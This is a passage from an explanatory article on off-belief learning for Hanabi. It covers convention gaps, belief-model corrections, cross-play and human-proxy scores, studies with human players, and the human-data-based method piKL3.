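Fukushima and colleagues provide a more exact test. For every card an agent played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. They define the convention gap as the difference between this predicted failure rate and the actual one. They ran 1,000 games per condition with the agents Hu and colleagues had released.

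At level 1, the cards played had an average predicted failure rate of 7.8%, but about 6% failed, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. At level 5, the predicted rate was 24.1%, but only about 2% failed, a gap of 21.7 points. The gap grew with each level.

A small gap is expected at level 1. Bob ignores Alice's reasons for hinting, but she favours useful hints, so the cards he plays succeed slightly more often than the hints' literal content predicts. The gap alone isn't enough to tell whether a player used the extra information. But level-5 agents played much riskier-looking cards than level-1 agents and failed less often, which is hard to explain unless they were relying on their partner's choices.

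The cross-play scores come from pairing agents that differ only in random seed. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether this test is enough for OBL.

### Errors in the belief model

The uniqueness theorem assumes exact beliefs, but the belief model only approximates them. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) identified a systematic error that arises because the model learns from games played at one level, but the program uses it on games played at the next. The mismatch is greatest at level 1, where the model has trained only on the short, failed games of random players and has to predict hands in games that score 20 points.

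The remedy, off-team belief learning, trains the belief model partly on positions from the next level's games. Training on those games directly would teach it the wrong beliefs, because it has to predict what the hands would be if the lower level had been playing. So at each position the program draws a fictitious hand from the belief model, advances the game by one action of the lower-level policy, and trains the model on the result. If the model is accurate up to one turn, this step makes it approximately accurate for the next.

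To make the problem easier to see, Cui and colleagues gave players two lives instead of three and removed the check that rejects impossible hands. During level-1 training, the ordinary belief model produced a possible hand on about 83% of turns, and the improved model did so on more than 99.5%. The improved model raised the level-1 cross-play score from 16.71 to 21.15. With the check in place, the improvement was smaller, from 20.17 to 21.05, so the error probably lowered scores less in the original experiments.

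Cui and colleagues also found that the policies were becoming too used to their own training partners. In the standard three-life game, ordinary OBL's cross-play score peaked at level 3 and then slipped, while its self-play score kept rising, from about 24.2 to 24.3. They therefore also trained each level in games with the levels directly above and below it, still using fictitious hands to interpret the past. The table gives the average cross-play scores when they broadened the training of both the policies and the belief models in this way.

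| Level | Ordinary OBL | Broader training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.50 | 21.61 |
| 2 | 23.75 | 23.78 |
| 3 | 24.10 | 24.22 |
| 4 | 24.03 | 24.29 |
| 5 | 23.99 | 24.30 |

With broader training, the gap between self-play and cross-play at level 5 fell from 1.28% of the self-play score to 0.16%. Cui and colleagues describe both remedies as heuristics that do not converge to exact solutions. The belief method can also fail if the new policy plays too differently from the games the model learned from.

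## Whether grounded signals make better partners for people

A high cross-play score shows that OBL agents can interpret one another's signals, but it doesn't guarantee that people can. Hu and colleagues argue that two people who have never met can't rely on a private code, so they share literal information and assume that the other person will respond sensibly. Strangers also think only a few steps ahead about what the other might infer, and fewer if they expect an inexperienced partner. An algorithm whose separate training runs agree can't depend on private codes either. Hu and colleagues treat these runs as a stand-in for people reasoning independently, so they expect success at zero-shot coordination (ZSC) to carry over to human partners. They call this the "ZSC hypothesis" and say their results validate it.

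Meta AI's post illustrates the argument with a variant of the pet game in which Bob guesses the colour of a card. Alice can send him the number 1 or 2 for free, or pay $1 to show him the card. Meta AI says people playing with a stranger would pay to show the card. OBL agents learn to do the same.

But human strangers may have more in common than two training runs do. They may speak the same language or have learned Hanabi from the same website, and some choices, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, stand out to both of them for cultural reasons. Zero-shot coordination excludes focal points by design, since the players may not coordinate on labels. Even beginners at Hanabi tend to play a card after a partial hint about it. A strictly grounded agent does not expect this, so it might hint at a card for some other reason, and its partner might play the card and lose a life.

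### Tests with a cloned player

In the Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues reported scores with a human proxy called Clone Bot, but not with people. They trained Clone Bot to predict players' moves in 240,954 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. They also paired OBL with Rank Bot and Color Bot, the rank-hinting and colour-hinting partners with which Other-Play scored so differently. The table gives average two-player scores, with cross-play for comparison. K-level is a form of cognitive hierarchy.

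| Agent | Cross-play | With Clone Bot | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 0.83 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 8.55 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| K-level | 17.17 | 13.03 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| OBL level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

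Every OBL level did much better with Clone Bot than Other-Play did, but level 1's lead over K-level is well within the margin of error. The largest improvement came between levels 1 and 2, when OBL agents start to draw conclusions from their partner's choices. In these tests, then, agents that built conventions on grounded signals did better than agents that relied on grounded signals alone. Even level 4 fell about four points short of the 21.01 that two copies of Clone Bot scored together.

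The table also counts against a strong version of the ZSC hypothesis. Other-Play beat both K-level and OBL level 1 in cross-play, but did far worse than either with Clone Bot. Playing well with Clone Bot evidently depends on which strategies the runs learn, as well as on whether those strategies are compatible with each other.

OBL's score with Rank Bot peaked at level 2 and then fell, possibly because of how OBL's conventions develop. Level-1 agents name a card's colour first in some situations and its rank first in others, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card they know they can play. Level-2 agents learn to infer meaning from that order, and later levels build on it. Higher-level agents end up relying on colour and rank information about equally when they play cards, as Clone Bot does, whereas Rank Bot relies heavily on rank. Other-Play's score with Rank Bot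 is little evidence of how it would do with unfamiliar partners, since Rank Bot came from one of the five Other-Play runs.

In three-player games, OBL's cross-play score rose from 20.41 at level 1 to 23.02 at level 4. With a three-player Clone Bot, the four levels scored 13.10, 14.09, 13.96 and 13.88, while Other-Play scored 12.18. The decline after level 2 is too small to distinguish from noise, but the continued gains in cross-play brought no visible benefit with this human proxy.

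### Sturdier human proxies

Clone Bot is an imperfect substitute for a person. A program that only imitates has few examples to follow in positions that people rarely reach, and an unfamiliar partner may lead it into many of them. For the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Foerster co-authored, Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built proxies in two stages. They first cloned players from 101,096 two-player games on the website hanab.live. They then improved the clones by reinforcement learning in self-play, using the training objective

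(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × distance from the cloned policy

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the proxy must stick to human habits. The two clones had lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of self-play games, and the finished proxies did so in 0.1% or fewer. The proxies' most probable move still matched the human player's 63% of the time, a drop of 3 and 8 percentage points from the clones.

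Entrants to the challenge may learn from 1,858 published two-player games. They then get one attempt of 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. The table shows some of the two-player results. A "best response" is an agent that learns to score as highly as possible with a fixed partner, in this case a clone.

| Agent | Human games available for training | Average score |
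|---|---|---|
| Best response, full dataset | about 100,000 | 22.59 |
| OBL level 4 | none | 21.04 |
| Best response, published games | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Dizdarević and colleagues at one point call the best response the top two-player entry, but OBL scored highest of the entries in their results. Only the agent with access to the full dataset, which was also used to build the proxies, did better. The proxies averaged 22.76 when playing with each other, and OBL scored within two points of that without having seen a human game.

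OBL also predicted real players' moves fairly well. Its geometric mean probability for the move the player actually made was about 26%, compared with about 58% for the proxies and 5% for a uniform guess over all 20 possible moves.

This is the best result for OBL with human-like partners, but it applies to players who use the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies followed in the hanab.live games. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix and adapt these conventions. The proxies may also be easier partners than Clone Bot, because they can recover from unusual positions. Other-Play, too, scored higher with them than with Clone Bot. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need to be validated in direct play with people. They tested only level 4, so their result does not show how a strictly grounded agent would do.

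They also tried DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, which averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt described the H-Group conventions. It played only 100 games and is now well behind the best models, so these scores are a poor guide to what language models can do today.

### Scores and preferences of real players

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested OBL with people. The 241 participants played with a range of agents, including OBL levels 1, 2 and 4, and rated them as teammates. Siu and colleagues then checked whether measurements taken without people, such as self-play and cross-play scores, could predict the ratings.

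Ratings should be tested separately from scores because people don't always like the partner they score best with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), much the same group had found that people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones, although they scored about the same with both.

OBL agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings and scored higher with people than agents trained with Other-Play or Any-Play, another method for zero-shot coordination. This fits an earlier Meta AI post, which reported without figures that many Hanabi players found OBL agents more intuitive than previous ones. Siu and colleagues show each agent's scores with people only in charts, so the exact size of OBL's lead is hard to determine.

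The results gave the ZSC hypothesis less support. Self-play and cross-play scores predicted people's preferences only weakly to moderately. When Siu and colleagues paired the agents with a mixed pool of other programs, OBL scored lower than both Other-Play and Any-Play, although it ranked above both with people. A developer who used such a test to choose a partner for people could therefore have picked the wrong agent. OBL seems to suit people for a reason these tests don't capture. Its grounded starting point is a plausible reason, but comparing OBL with other algorithms can't isolate that cause, because the algorithms differ in many ways.

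### How much people infer beyond the literal hint

Fukushima and colleagues also calculated the convention gap for people. As with the OBL agents, the gap is the failure rate predicted from literal information minus the actual failure rate, and it should be near zero if a partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. For example, suppose the literal information leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of them playable. The predicted failure rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players who play such cards fail only 12.5% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points.

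Fukushima and colleagues analysed 9,017 plays by 155 people on hanab.live. Based on the literal information alone, 31.4% of the plays should have failed, but only 5.3% did. This gap of 26.2 points is larger than at any OBL level, where it ranged from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The gap alone can't show that people used more than the literal information, but their card choices suggest that they did, since the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. Experienced human pairs seem to rely heavily on what their partner's choices imply, and by this measure the strictly grounded agent resembles them least. Casual players may have a smaller gap, since the hanab.live community publishes and studies its conventions.

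Similar gaps can come from different conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) found a gap of 27.6 points in a second set of hanab.live games. In one of the paper's breakdowns of the cards played, the human plays were mostly "finesses", in which a player plays a card that no hint has pointed at because the partner's behaviour implies that it is playable. The level-5 agents mostly played cards whose rank or full identity they knew. A level-5 agent might therefore not recognise a finesse when a person expects it to.

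The gap also doesn't measure how much information passed between the players or how well they cooperated. If the deck is fairly shuffled and players know only what they have seen in the game, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices depended on hidden cards in some way beyond the literal content, but it doesn't show that the players shared a convention.

Games between people and hand-coded agents come closer to testing whether literal hints are good enough for a human partner. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 such games from an earlier study, which used three agents. Outer gives hints that tell its partner something new. Intentional decides what it wants the person to do and picks a hint that should prompt that action. Full does the same, and also reads the person's hints as prompts for action.

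| Partner | Predicted failure rate of people's plays | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |

Judged by the literal information, people took similar risks with all three partners, but they failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more of the remaining possibilities for the person's hand, 39% on average compared with about 36% for the other two. But when a person responded to a hint by playing a card, the play failed 31% of the time after a hint from Outer and about 8% of the time after one from Intentional or Full. People apparently took hints as advice to play, whether or not the agent had chosen them for that purpose. Fukushima and colleagues also found the difference from Outer when they compared the same person's games with different agents.

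An OBL level-1 agent would probably be a better partner than Outer, because it chooses hints to help its partner act. It might still misjudge a person who reads more into a hint than it expects, and it ignores what a person implies by *not* hinting. Something similar happened when Fukushima and colleagues paired level 1 with level 5. In one seating, when the level-1 agent played cards that no hint had pointed at, the plays failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal information predicted, presumably because the level-5 agent would have hinted at those cards had they been playable. Such plays were only 4% of the total, and the overall gap was close to zero, so an average can hide this kind of misunderstanding.

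### Learning conventions from human games

If people rely on conventions this much, an agent could learn them from records of human play. Hu and Foerster also worked on this approach. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced piKL3, which starts with a model trained to imitate human play in about 240,000 Board Game Arena games. The method uses search to improve the model's play and create human-like partners of different strengths, then trains a best response to those partners. During the game, it searches again to avoid serious mistakes.

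All three steps balance a move's value against how likely a person would be to make it. In the search, the basic rule is

P(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

where π(a) is the probability of move a under a reference policy, initially the human clone, and Q(a) is the move's estimated value. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth one point more. With λ = 2, the rule gives B a probability of 29%. With λ = 0.5, it gives B 65%. A larger λ therefore keeps the agent closer to human habits.

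In the first experiment, 56 volunteers each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3 and one with a simpler best response to a clone, without knowing which was which. They averaged 14.54 with the experts, 17.18 with piKL3 and 16.73 with the simpler agent. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain. The human experts averaged 23.14 with the 14 volunteers who were also experts, but only 9.12 with the 17 beginners. Skill explains part of the difference, but Hu and colleagues point out that experts have also settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to one another. These conventions are less useful with someone who has never learned them, the situation OBL's first level is designed for.

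In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, and had perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058).

Neither experiment included OBL. Hu and colleagues considered the comparison unfair because methods that use no human data score around 16 with a cloned player, compared with around 23 for theirs. But those scores exaggerate how much human data helps with real people, because the agents that used it had trained with a clone of the same population. In the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which had more robust proxies, the full-data best response beat OBL by only 1.55 points, even though it had also used the proxies' training data.

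The main argument for OBL is that such data are often unavailable. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that piKL3 needs a large number of human games, and Dizdarević and colleagues argue that many real applications won't have comparable records. Their results suggest that the amount of data matters a great deal, since the best response beat OBL with about 100,000 games but lost to it with 1,858. Hanabi players have already recorded hundreds of thousands of games, so the case for using them in Hanabi is good.

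People do things with a new partner that neither a fixed set of human conventions nor an OBL level covers. In the Off-Belief Learning paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game, which OBL does not do. If a person keeps using colour hints in an unusual way, a level-4 agent still interprets them as if they came from a level-3 agent. OBL also doesn't capture how people try to discard predictably so that their partner can plan around it. Tests with human proxies may understate these limitations, because the proxies can react to unexpected moves but, unlike people, don't learn from one game to the next. Hu and colleagues conclude that forming conventions during play will require "fundamentally new methods".
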